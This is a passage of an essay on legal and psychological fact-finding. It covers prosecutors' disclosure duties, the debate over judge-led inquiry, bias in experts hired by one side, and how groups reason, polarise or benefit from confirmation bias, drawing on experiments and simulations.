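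Block and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to think that disclosure duties help accuracy, since adversarial procedure did better once Mr. Right had a clue, and disclosure gives both sides information that only one of them had. The disclosure may not have to be complete. A list of everyone the police interviewed might be enough for a good defence lawyer to find the witness who saw a different man.

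The weakness of the American duty is that the prosecutor decides what counts as favourable and material. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of adversarial lawyering, argues that legal actors' views of a case shift to fit their role, much as the debaters' beliefs did. A prosecutor who has become sure that the defendant is guilty may sincerely believe that the witness who saw a different man is mistaken, and so consider that evidence immaterial. Requiring prosecutors to disclose the whole file leaves less to their judgment, although it can't reveal what the police never wrote down. Many defendants also have to decide whether to plead guilty without seeing evidence that undermines the credibility of prosecution witnesses, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose it before a plea agreement.

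### Langbein's case for judge-led fact-finding

The best-known modern argument that American courts should copy continental ones is John Langbein's *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). Langbein, a legal historian, wanted to keep a role for lawyers. In the German civil courts he described, they file claims, suggest lines of inquiry and argue about the law, but they generally do not interview witnesses before the judge has.

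Langbein mainly argued that lawyers damage evidence by preparing it. Damaska had explained a decade earlier that a witness senses what a partisan lawyer hopes to hear and may fill gaps in her memory to match. Cross-examination comes too late to restore the original memory. Langbein also argued that a judge in charge of the inquiry can go straight to the issue that decides the case. If the cyclist's claim fails unless the driver was speeding, the judge can examine the driver's speed first and may never need to hear about her back.

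Walpin replied to Langbein almost point by point. He argued that keeping lawyers away from witnesses does not protect witnesses from influence, because friends and relatives with fewer scruples can still talk to them. That is true, but a relative probably does less systematic damage than a professional with a theory of the case. Walpin's answer about efficiency is stronger. American courts can already decide a case early by summary judgment if no relevant dispute remains after the parties have investigated the facts. A judge who goes straight to the issue that seems decisive may have chosen the wrong one. Walpin reported that he had often seen a good lawyer change a sceptical judge's mind by bringing out further facts.

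He also objected that an inquisitorial judge has to consider his other cases and the state's budget, while a lawyer thinks only of the client, and that an unhappy party can hire another lawyer but nobody can replace the judge. The Philadelphia figures count heavily against both points. The appointed lawyers there had too many cases and too little money, and most of their clients could not replace them. When the parties control the search for evidence, it depends on what each can afford. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) reached a similar conclusion from a theoretical model. In that model, adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the state controls what is spent on investigation.

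Walpin objects that German civil judges write a summary of the testimony instead of keeping a verbatim transcript. A summary can change what a witness said, and the judge writes it without knowing what later witnesses will say. If a cyclist testifies that a car "came round fast" and the judge writes that it was speeding, a lawyer can no longer use her exact words when the next witness describes the bend. The judge also keeps what fits their understanding of the case at the time, so an early misunderstanding can become part of the record.

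The most serious objection to Langbein is Fuller's worry that a lone investigator fixes on one account. Damaska shared it, although he thought the psychological pitfalls of questioning were easy to exaggerate. Judges who have read the file usually know about this danger, and he thought their awareness reduces it without removing it. He also acknowledged that much of this was intuition, even among experimental psychologists. The experiments have not tested judges who start with a preconception and then ask the questions themselves. The 1972 study gave its judges a preconception but did not let them ask questions. Block and colleagues' referees did ask questions, but so far as their procedure is described, they had no preconception at the start.

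Since Germany abolished the office of investigating judge in 1975, prosecutors have questioned suspects and witnesses before criminal trials. A German criminal judge who studies the case file may therefore begin with the prosecutors' theory, even if they tried to be fair. An American juror begins without the file, but by the time she can follow up an answer that puzzles her, it is probably too late.

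Some continental lawyers called the judge's double role psychologically unbearable. Damaska described a modest remedy, in which the judge keeps access to the file but the file is too short for him to reach a final opinion from it. He would know enough to ask about the ladder and the phone, but would have to wait for the answers. Researchers could use Damaska's filmed crime to test how short the file can be before the judge's questions get worse, by giving different judges different amounts to read.

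## Expert witnesses hired by one side

Judges need experts on questions they can't assess themselves, so they may not notice when an expert is wrong. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver over a collision. The judge can form his own view of a witness's testimony about how fast the car was going. But if a surgeon testifies that the collision damaged the cyclist's spine, the judge would need medical training to know whether the scan supports that claim. If the driver hires a second surgeon who disagrees, the judge has to choose between two people who know far more about medicine than he does.

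Expert opinion is also easier to slant than a document. The cyclist's lawyer can withhold a scan but cannot change it, whereas a surgeon can honestly read a shadow on that scan as a fresh injury or as ordinary wear. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, notes that American law generally presumes that experts are impartial, whoever pays them. Psychologists call the drift of an expert's opinion towards the hiring side "adversarial allegiance".

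### The same files for both sides

Some American states can keep sex offenders confined after their sentences end if a court finds them too dangerous to release. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini found that in such cases, the prosecution's experts tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than the defence's experts did. But the lawyers might have chosen experts who already leaned towards their side. To rule this out, the researchers had to assign experts to sides themselves.

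*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on whether experts favour the side that hires them. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 psychologists and psychiatrists accepted free training in two risk assessments, and 108 returned three weeks later to score case files for $100 each. A retired lawyer told half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He spent 15 minutes giving his supposed side's view of sex offenders and hinted at more paid work. Everyone then scored the same files, and only four detected the deception.

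The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) measures psychopathic traits on a scale up to 40 and requires the expert to judge, for instance, whether the offender is glib. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending mostly from recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions. In the experiment's three main cases, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about 3 points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defense. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. Static-99R scores differed less, and *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), an account by a forensic psychologist, reports a statistically significant difference in only one of four cases.

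The experts had more room for interpretation on the PCL-R. As Kunda's account would predict, an expert who would welcome a high score can find a reasonable justification for calling a man glib, but not for adding a conviction to his record. Experts also have some choice about how to present a score once it is fixed. Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts about their use of the Static-99R, in a study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting the score that conveyed the lowest possible risk.

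Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that when the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. He said normal variation should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of allegiance, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. In one case, the prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34.

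A rough calculation can separate the two sources of disagreement. If a 3-point gap equals 0.85 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 3.5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an expert would give a score more than six points higher than a randomly chosen colleague on the same side about 11% of the time. Adding the 3-point gap between the sides raises this to 27%, close to the reported 29%. So allegiance more than doubles the frequency of large gaps, but large gaps would be fairly common even without it.

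According to the researchers' project report, reproduced in the grant database Grantome, all the experts who answered follow-up surveys agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it. Those in public employment suspected private practitioners of bias, and older experts suspected younger ones. The researchers found no link between the bias and experience, speciality or attitudes towards sex offenders, so a court could not easily avoid it by choosing experts with better credentials.

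We can't tell from the experiment whether loyalty, the lawyer's opinions or the hope of more work changed the scores. In a real case, an expert may spend weeks with a lawyer, which could make the bias larger. But she also expects the other side to question her in court, which might restrain her. Nobody questioned the experts in this study.

### Experts who already lean one way

Being hired by one side can change an expert's opinion, but experts may also choose which side to work for. Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whether they would evaluate a defendant in a capital case for the prosecution, the defence or the court. The psychologists also answered 15 questions measuring their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9.

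| Would accept capital cases from | Number | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 140 | 3.33 |
| None of them | 42 | 2.69 |
| Defence only, or defence and court | 18 | 2.04 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Prosecution only, or prosecution and court | 0 | – |

Neal asked psychologists whom they would work for in capital cases, but did not test whether their attitudes affected their conclusions. Strong opponents of the death penalty were more likely to say they would work only for the defence, but nobody said they would work only for the prosecution. About two-thirds would work for anyone, so self-selection cannot explain most of the disagreement between experts unless the few who choose sides take many of the cases. Opponents were also more likely to refuse capital cases altogether, which leaves courts with willing experts who are somewhat less opposed to the death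 penalty than the profession as a whole.

Lawyers also choose which experts to call, and this can produce a large gap between the two sides' experts even if every expert is honest. Suppose surgeons are asked how much of the cyclist's disability came from the accident, and their estimates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each lawyer consults two surgeons and calls only the more favourable one. On average, the cyclist's expert will then say 55.6% and the driver's 44.4%. This gap is 1.1 standard deviations, larger than the biggest effect of hiring that Murrie and colleagues measured. If each lawyer consults five surgeons, the gap grows to about 23 points. If the driver's insurer consults five and the cyclist can afford only one, the average of the two experts' estimates falls from 50% to about 44%.

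Drift and selection need different remedies. Concealing the client's identity could prevent drift, but it would change nothing in this example, because no surgeon slanted her opinion. Requiring each side to name every expert it consulted would let the judge allow for selection, but it would not stop an expert from drifting after she was hired. Assigning experts at random from a list would prevent lawyers from picking sympathetic ones, although the list itself may be skewed if people with certain views stay off it.

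In real disputes it is often unclear which remedy would help more. *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of radiologists looking for signs of asbestos exposure. Radiologists working for plaintiffs reported such signs far more often than radiologists who did not know which side they were working for. Working for plaintiffs may have biased the radiologists' readings, or the lawyers may have kept hiring the ones who found the most disease.

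### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Making experts follow a stricter method might also remedy drift. Richards Heuer designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for intelligence analysts, who often have to choose between several explanations of incomplete evidence. An analyst lists the possible explanations, then the evidence, including anything she would have expected to find but did not. She then marks in a table whether each item is consistent with each explanation (+), inconsistent with it (−) or neutral (0).

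She then deletes any item with the same mark in every column, since it cannot help her choose. She provisionally prefers the explanation with the fewest minuses, even if another has more pluses. Next she re-examines the items on which this conclusion depends, reports how likely each explanation is, and names future findings that would suggest she was wrong. For the cyclist, the table might look like this:

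| Evidence | Accident injured her | Old back trouble returned | She is not injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says her back hurts | + | + | + |
| A scan shows a damaged disc | + | + | − |
| No back treatment in the year before the accident | + | − | 0 |
| A neighbour saw her carrying furniture | − | − | + |

The analyst deletes the first row. "Accident injured her" and "She is not injured" then tie, with one minus each. But the method has no rule for what counts as a single item. If the driver's expert lists the table and the chairs she carried separately, the accident explanation gets a second minus and "She is not injured" wins. If the cyclist's expert lists the damaged disc and the swelling around it separately, the accident explanation wins. Both experts have followed the method, and each gets a result that supports their client.

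Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested whether ACH reduces adversarial allegiance. They recruited 159 German psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess the credibility of witness statements. Each received a letter and a summary of a phone call asking for an expert opinion on a suspected case of child sexual abuse. The request came from the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution (a lawyer who represents the alleged victim alongside the public prosecutor). All participants then read the same deliberately ambiguous case file.

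The researchers gave about half the participants three explanations to compare (the abuse happened, the child was lying, or suggestion had shaped the child's account) and guided them through the main steps of ACH. The others used the normal German approach, which also requires experts to consider alternative explanations, but with less structure. Participants rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100 and named the evidence they found most compelling. The researchers scored these evidence choices from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the accessory prosecution).

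| Hired by | Credibility, normal method | Credibility, ACH | Evidence score, normal method | Evidence score, ACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory prosecution | 27.6 | 26.8 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| Court | 24.2 | 31.6 | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Defence | 21.5 | 19.0 | −0.80 | −0.94 |

The credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the sides (p = 0.060), but the choice of evidence did (p = 0.047). Participants working for the defence chose evidence more favourable to the defence than those working for the accessory prosecution did. Neither group differed significantly from the one working for the court. The two p-values are close together, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05, and in each case the hiring party accounted for about 4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The results are therefore weak grounds for concluding that hiring changes which evidence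 experts notice but not what they decide.

ACH had no significant effect on either measure. Of the 31 participants who used it for the defence, 26 chose only evidence that favoured the defence. This may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that filling in a table makes people more even-handed.

Otzipka and Volbert planned to recruit 206 people but had trouble finding enough with the necessary knowledge. More than half the final sample were still studying, only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology, and none had formal training in ACH. Each party's letter argued for its own position, so participants may have been influenced by the arguments they read first rather than by loyalty. The case had no correct answer, so the experiment measured bias but not accuracy.

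Earlier attempts that the paper reviews were also discouraging. Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance by sending people letters from opposing sides, but neither telling people to consider evidence on both sides nor giving them three alternative scenarios reduced it. Arbiyah and colleagues presented an alternative scenario before people read the file. They found no effect in either of two experiments, and only a very small effect on judgments of guilt when they combined the data. In the second experiment, however, the letters did not produce allegiance. Tests of ACH on other tasks have had mixed results, including some reduction of confirmation bias among laypeople but little among experienced participants.

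### Whether an opposing expert corrects the bias

American courts mostly rely on the other side to correct a biased expert by cross-examining her and calling its own expert. Wong and colleagues pointed out that this works well only if the two experts err by similar amounts in opposite directions and the jury settles on something close to the average. They thought researchers had not adequately tested these assumptions.

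*When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) gives some reason to doubt the first assumption. Two independent raters rescored the PCL-R for 44 real offenders whom experts for both sides had already scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.95 with each other, 0.29 with the state's experts and 0.14 with the defence's. The raters also gave significantly higher scores than the experts. Since the state's experts had generally scored these offenders higher than the defence's had, the average of the two sides' scores would have been further from the independent raters' score than the state's score was.

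The independent score may not be the right one. The raters worked only from files, whereas an expert may also interview the offender, and two raters can agree closely while making the same mistake. In another 44 cases, where only the state had reported a score, the raters' agreement with the state's experts was much higher, at 0.63. Rufino and colleagues suggested that the defence may seek its own score mainly when an offender is hard to assess. If so, judges most often hear from two experts in cases that even neutral experts would find difficult.

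Wong and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that jurors may ignore the strengths and weaknesses of both experts' testimony and side with the more confident or likeable party, or follow their original intuition. Other research by Murrie and Boccaccini suggests that jurors in sex offender cases are more inclined to doubt the defence's experts than the state's. This would be sensible if defence experts were usually less accurate, but jurors who apply it as a general rule will be wrong whenever the state's expert is the less accurate one.

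Jurors seem to care whether an expert knew which side was paying. Robertson and Yokum showed mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with an expert on each side. When one expert had formed an opinion without knowing which side had asked for it, jurors found that expert more credible and were more likely to decide in that side's favour. It is reasonable for jurors to discount partisan opinions in this way, but the study doesn't show that they can tell a good opinion from a bad one. They might trust an expert who didn't know the client just as much when the expert was mistaken.

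Cross-examination can reveal an expert's fee and how often she has worked for the same lawyers. It is less likely to expose a drift toward their side that she hasn't noticed. An opposing lawyer who wants to test her reasoning on a similar patient would probably need his own expert to choose the comparison.

### Experts who do not know who hired them

Robertson has proposed that an independent organisation choose an expert at random from a list and send them the file without revealing the client. The client could use a favourable report in court and keep an unfavourable one secret. This would deal with drift and prevent lawyers from choosing experts known to be sympathetic. But a rich party could keep requesting blind reports until it got one it liked, and jurors would then give that report extra credit. To prevent this, the organisation could tell the court how many reports each side had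 requested.

Wong and colleagues tested whether hiding the client's identity from experts makes them more accurate. They asked 580 people, mostly scientific society members with advanced degrees, about an imaginary theft. Face-recognition software had identified the defendant as having used a stairwell. About 10% of the people in the building had used it. The software flagged 99% of them, but wrongly flagged 11% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it would therefore flag 99 of the 100 who used the stairwell and 99 of the 900 who did not, so the chance that the defendant had used it was 50%.

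Some participants thought they were advising the prosecution, some thought they were advising the defence, and a blinded group did not know which side they were advising. Without further help, 88% of participants gave the wrong answer. The average error was 34.8 percentage points in the prosecution group, 32.6 in the defence group and 33.6 in the blinded group. Across the whole experiment, the blinded group was not significantly more accurate than either of the other groups.

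This experiment tests accuracy directly, but it is a rather weak test of blinding because participants met no lawyer and had little reason to feel loyal to anyone. Most of the errors came from the difficulty of the problem, which blinding cannot fix. Murrie and colleagues found a clearer bias but had no correct score to compare with. An experiment that combined their realistic hiring with a question that has a known answer would be far more informative.

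Concealing the client isn't always enough, because other information in the file can affect the expert's judgment. In one study that Wong and colleagues describe, fingerprint examiners saw prints they had earlier judged to match, and most changed their minds when someone suggested that the match was known to be false. One response is to have experts record an opinion on the most objective and relevant evidence before they see anything more suggestive.

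Experts can disagree about the order in which to examine evidence. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview first, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some thought the recording was the most accurate evidence, and others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them. The survey did not test which order leads to better judgments.

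### Experts appointed by the court or questioned together

When a court appoints an expert, neither party can choose her or pay her to agree with it. Hawaii appoints three examiners in serious criminal cases to assess whether a defendant's mental state makes him legally responsible, so disagreement among them is unlikely to come from adversarial allegiance (Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini, 2013, *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*). They still disagree often. In a study of 150 reports on 50 defendants, all three examiners agreed in only 23 cases (described in Acklin and Velasquez, 2021, *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*). In later research, agreement between pairs of examiners averaged 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

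If a question of criminal responsibility has one right answer, at least one examiner must be wrong when they disagree, so at least 27 of the 150 reports, or 18%, were mistaken. The true figure could be much higher, because all three examiners can make the same mistake. Criminal responsibility is partly a legal judgment, so there may not always be one right answer, but neutral experts clearly can disagree. A court that appoints only one examiner will not see this disagreement and may trust her more than it should. Appointing three reveals it, at roughly three times the cost. None of this research compares court-appointed experts with party-appointed ones on cases where the right answer is known.

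Some Australian courts bring opposing experts together to work through their differences, which lawyers call a "hot tub". In concurrent testimony, experts can also give evidence side by side and question each other's reasoning. A surgeon may spot a weak argument that a lawyer would miss, and may find it harder to make an extreme claim in front of another surgeon. But lawyers still choose the experts, who may already have committed to a position in writing. An expert who is right may also give way to one who is more forceful or eminent.

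Kovera's *Expert Evidence* describes three completed rounds of data collection on how concurrent testimony affects psychologists' allegiance, jurors' decisions and lawyers' choice of experts. It gives no results because the analysis was still under way.

The closest evidence on accuracy comes from the stairwell problem. Before the main experiment, Wong and colleagues gave it to 12 scientists with doctorates, who exchanged their reasoning anonymously. Ten were right at first and all 12 in the second round, although one of the two who changed did so without referring to the others' arguments. In the main experiment, some participants learned in advance that this panel had unanimously answered 50%, but did not see its reasoning. Their average error was only about 3.5 points smaller than the other participants'. Experts may therefore need to see each other's arguments, not just their conclusions,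 to correct a mistake. But the panel members had no clients, and a probability problem can be settled by proof, unlike a dispute over what caused a damaged disc.

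## Groups that argue without a judge

The scientists who exchanged their reasoning about the stairwell problem had no judge. Juries and committees work similarly, since every member argues a case and also weighs everyone else's. If people favour their own side when they argue, such a group seems to have nobody neutral to correct their bias. Some psychologists think the group can still reach accurate conclusions, and that the bias even helps.

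### Biased speakers and strict listeners

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce and judge arguments, an idea known as the argumentative theory. They argued that people would stop listening to each other if listening regularly harmed them, so listeners check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether his claim fits what they already believe. These checks protect listeners from lies but also lead them to reject useful truths. A speaker they don't trust can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing that it would be inconsistent to reject his conclusion.

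Mercier and Sperber argue that people look for reasons on their own side because other reasons would not help them persuade anyone. People also settle for weak reasons at first, since a listener's objections will show which points need better ones, and answering those objections is less work than preparing for every possible one. But a listener who accepts a bad argument may be harmed by it, so Mercier and Sperber expect people to be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, and demanding when they judge other people's. Kunda traced biased reasoning to a wish for a particular conclusion, but on this theory having a position to defend is enough to bias someone's reasoning.

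When people disagree, their biases can lead them to divide the work of finding evidence. Suppose one engineer thinks that metal fatigue cracked a bridge and another blames a bad weld. Each looks for evidence for her own explanation and for faults in the other's, so together they examine both. This resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's case for hiring two advocates, except that nobody has to pay the engineers to take sides. For this to work, the engineers must disagree at the start, since neither would investigate fatigue if both suspected the weld. Each must also be willing to accept a better argument.

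### The four-card problem

Psychologists have often tested group reasoning with the Wason selection task, a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule to test is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

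| Card | Could the hidden side break the rule? |
|---|---|
| E | Yes, if it is an odd number |
| K | No, because the rule applies only to vowels |
| 4 | No, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant here |
| 7 | Yes, if it is a vowel |

The answer is E and 7. Many people choose E and 4, though the 4 could only provide an example that fits the rule. Only 10% to 20% of people solve the task alone, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). When David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70% to 80% solved it.

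A majority vote could not produce this improvement. If 15% of people can solve the task alone and we sort people at random into groups of five, solvers will be in the majority in only about 3% of groups, and about 56% of groups will have at least one solver. For 70% of groups to succeed, lone solvers must nearly always persuade the others, and some groups must find an answer that no member had at the start. Psychologists call it "truth wins" when one correct member is enough for the group to succeed.

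Later work supports both parts of this explanation. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) analysed 500 online conversations about the task. When the researchers first published these conversations, they reported that in 43.8% of the groups that ended with the right answer, no member had found it alone. Groups with more varied ideas also tended to do better, but the researchers did not assign ideas at random, so abler groups may have had more of them.

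### Arguments or confidence?

A group might also follow whichever member sounds most certain. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this with other puzzles. In one, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

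To remove the influence of a speaker's confidence, the researchers gave people a short written argument from an earlier participant, with no voice, face or credentials attached. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed to the right one, and 62 of them could then explain it. None of the 19 people who started with the right answer switched after reading an argument for the wrong one. People who were surer of the wrong answer were no less likely to abandon it. The researchers also changed the question so that "can't tell" became correct, then showed people the same arguments. Only one of 26 people with the right answer changed it, so the argument for "yes" had worked because of its logic, not its wording.

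They then had students solve the original puzzle alone and in groups of three to five. Only 22% of students solved it alone, compared with 14 of 22 groups (64%). All 11 groups with at least one member who had solved it alone adopted that member's answer. In five of these groups, a single solver persuaded members who had all agreed on the same wrong answer, and in four, the most confident member had been wrong. The researchers excluded another group that had a solver but gave a different answer because its members argued that a widow may be neither married nor unmarried. Even if we count that group as a failure, 11 of the 12 groups with a solver adopted the correct answer.

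Afterwards, the students worked alone on two new puzzles of the same type, one of which had the answer "can't tell". They solved both in 39% of cases, whereas 22% had solved the original puzzle alone. Students who had simply deferred to a confident colleague would have struggled to do this.

Confidence mattered more in some other experiments. Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds three arithmetic problems. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child with the right answer settled on it, but on the third only 8 of 13 did. The third was based on an old puzzle in which a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but many people say $10 because he seems to lose $10 when he buys the horse back. The proof takes two subtractions, yet of the four groups in which the children with the right answer were less confident on average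 than those with a wrong one, only one got it right.

Adults can make the same mistake. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve easy mathematical problems, and when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who were alone in having the right answer sometimes withheld it if they were unsure. Trouche and colleagues replied that some people get multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and a guesser has no good argument. That is a fair point, but it means the right answer prevails only when someone can explain it and is willing to speak up.

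People are much less likely to accept an answer when they see it without the reasoning. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a puzzle spread through large groups that could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers. The scientists' unanimous answer to the stairwell problem also had little effect on people who had not seen the reasoning.

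*Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* reports that competitive auctions taught people to solve the Wason task as well as group discussion did, although the bidders had conflicting interests. The researchers credited pooled information and feedback from payoffs. So people can learn from their rivals if they soon find out which answers pay, but a jury rarely finds out whether it was right.

### Rejecting one's own argument

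The argumentative theory also predicts that people judge the same argument more strictly when it comes from someone else. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this by deception in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They asked 237 people to solve five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and to explain their choices. The participants then saw each problem again with another person's answer and explanation, and could change their minds. But on one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's, and told the participant that they had originally given a different answer.

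About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. In a second experiment with 174 people, those last two rates were 69% and 43%.

The second experiment also measured how critical people were of their own reasons when they knew the reasons were theirs. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Having to give reasons did not help them find their mistakes. Few changed their answers, and the share who did was not significantly higher among those who were wrong (17%) than among those who were right (13%).

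These results fit the theory well, but part of the improvement may have another cause. Participants first chose among five answers. When they saw the problem again, they were shown two answers, one of which was always right, and nearly everyone picked one of the two. Someone who ignored the arguments and picked one of these at random would be right half the time. In the first experiment, the participants who missed the trick improved from 41% right to 62%. They did better than chance, so they could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but having fewer options may explain much of the gain. People who had been right at first were also more likely to notice the trick, so these results come disproportionately from people who had been wrong.

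### When nobody can prove the answer

All these puzzles have an answer that people can check once they have heard the reasoning. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis called such problems "intellective". For a group to adopt the correct answer, the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to follow. In one experiment by Levin and Druyan, 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. Trouche and colleagues pointed out that the problem depended on a distinction between two kinds of speed that the children had probably never met, so the arguments for the wrong answer may have been better.

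Most disputes that go to a court or a committee cannot be settled by such a demonstration. A juror who thinks that the cyclist's back was already bad cannot prove it in two lines, even if she is right. The others have to weigh many arguments, each sound but inconclusive, so the result depends on which ones somebody mentions.

In a group that already agrees, most people will mention arguments on the same side. Suppose five councillors are considering a new road, and each knows three good arguments for it and one against, with no overlap between them. If they mention only the arguments in favour, each councillor ends up knowing 15 arguments for the road and one against, so the ratio shifts from 3:1 to 15:1. If they mentioned every argument, each would know 15 for and five against, and the ratio would stay at 3:1. Judging each argument strictly cannot fix this, because all the arguments they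 heard were good.

Psychologists use the term "group polarisation" for the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking. In a 1970 experiment, David Myers and George Bishop put high-school students into groups with similar racial attitudes. Discussion made the more prejudiced groups more prejudiced and the less prejudiced groups less so. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Ten groups, each from a single city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In private answers afterwards, the Boulder residents had generally moved further left and the Colorado Springs residents further right. Opinions within groups also became more uniform.

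Opinions can become more extreme without becoming less accurate. Five people who have each found separate evidence for the same conclusion should be surer of it together than any of them was alone. But when groups move in opposite directions on a factual question, at least one of them must be moving away from the truth. The Colorado questions were partly about values, so we can't tell from the experiment how much accuracy the groups lost. It does show that discussion can strengthen whatever view a group starts with, whether or not that view is correct. People may also shift to fit in, in which case the arguments matter less.

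### A model in which stubborn people help the group

Bias might also help a group by keeping it from settling too early. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) studied this with a computer simulation in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*. A group of simulated agents has to find out which of two slot-machine arms pays more often. Arm B pays 50% of the time and arm A 49.9%. The agents could also represent doctors comparing two treatments that work almost equally well.

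Each agent keeps a count of wins and losses for each arm. The counts start at random values so that agents begin with different favourites. In every round, each agent pulls the arm with the better record 1,000 times and reports the result to everyone. Agents without bias add all the reported results to their counts. Since the arms are so similar, 1,000 pulls of A will beat 1,000 pulls of B nearly half the time. A run of bad luck can therefore convince everyone that B is worse. They then stop testing it, so they get no new evidence that could correct the mistake.

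A biased agent is less likely to accept results that seem improbable given its current counts. If it thinks that a result had probability λ, then

chance of accepting the result = λᵗ

where t is the strength of the bias. When t is zero, the agent accepts everything. The table shows what happens when an agent with a very long record of an arm paying 50% of the time hears about 1,000 new pulls.

| Wins reported | λ | Accepts if t = 0.25 | Accepts if t = 0.5 | Accepts if t = 0.75 |
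|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 450 | 0.017% | 11% | 1.3% | 0.15% |

Agents always accept their own results, but an agent who prefers B will ignore many reports from others of B doing badly and keep testing it. As long as somebody tests B, the evidence accumulates and eventually favours it. Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulated groups for each setting and found that groups chose B more often as t rose from 0 to 0.75. But the biased groups took longer to agree on an arm. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, whereas at the strongest bias some still had not after 30,000.

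In earlier work, Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a stronger bias, in which agents completely ignored any result whose probability fell below a threshold. Some groups then split permanently, because agents who preferred A dismissed all the evidence for B, however much further testing the others did. With the milder bias, even a very surprising result has some chance of being accepted, so the group always agrees eventually.

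The first row of the table suggests that confirmation bias is only part of what helps these groups. At the mildest setting shown, an agent rejects 60% of the reports that exactly match what it expects, so much of the benefit may come from agents learning less from each other. Gabriel and O'Connor note that similar improvements occur in other models when agents communicate less or groups distrust each other. An organisation could perhaps get the same benefit more cheaply by paying a few people to keep testing the unpopular option.

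Unlike lawyers, the agents also report every result honestly, including results that count against their favourite. They are biased only in what they accept from others. Mercier and Sperber say almost the reverse, that people are one-sided in what they offer and fairly good at judging what they hear. The simulation therefore supports the general idea that biased individuals can form an accurate group, but not the argumentative theory's account of how they do it.

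Real groups may not have the right amount of bias either. In the summary of a talk at the LSE, the philosopher Kevin Zollman described a related model in which biased scientists do better than unbiased ones, but small changes in who communicates with whom could turn these communities from excellent to abysmal. The philosopher Uwe Peters has argued that scientists' confirmation bias can make science more reliable as a whole. That may be true of some fields, but it is hard to tell from these models which ones.

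### Objections to the argumentative theory

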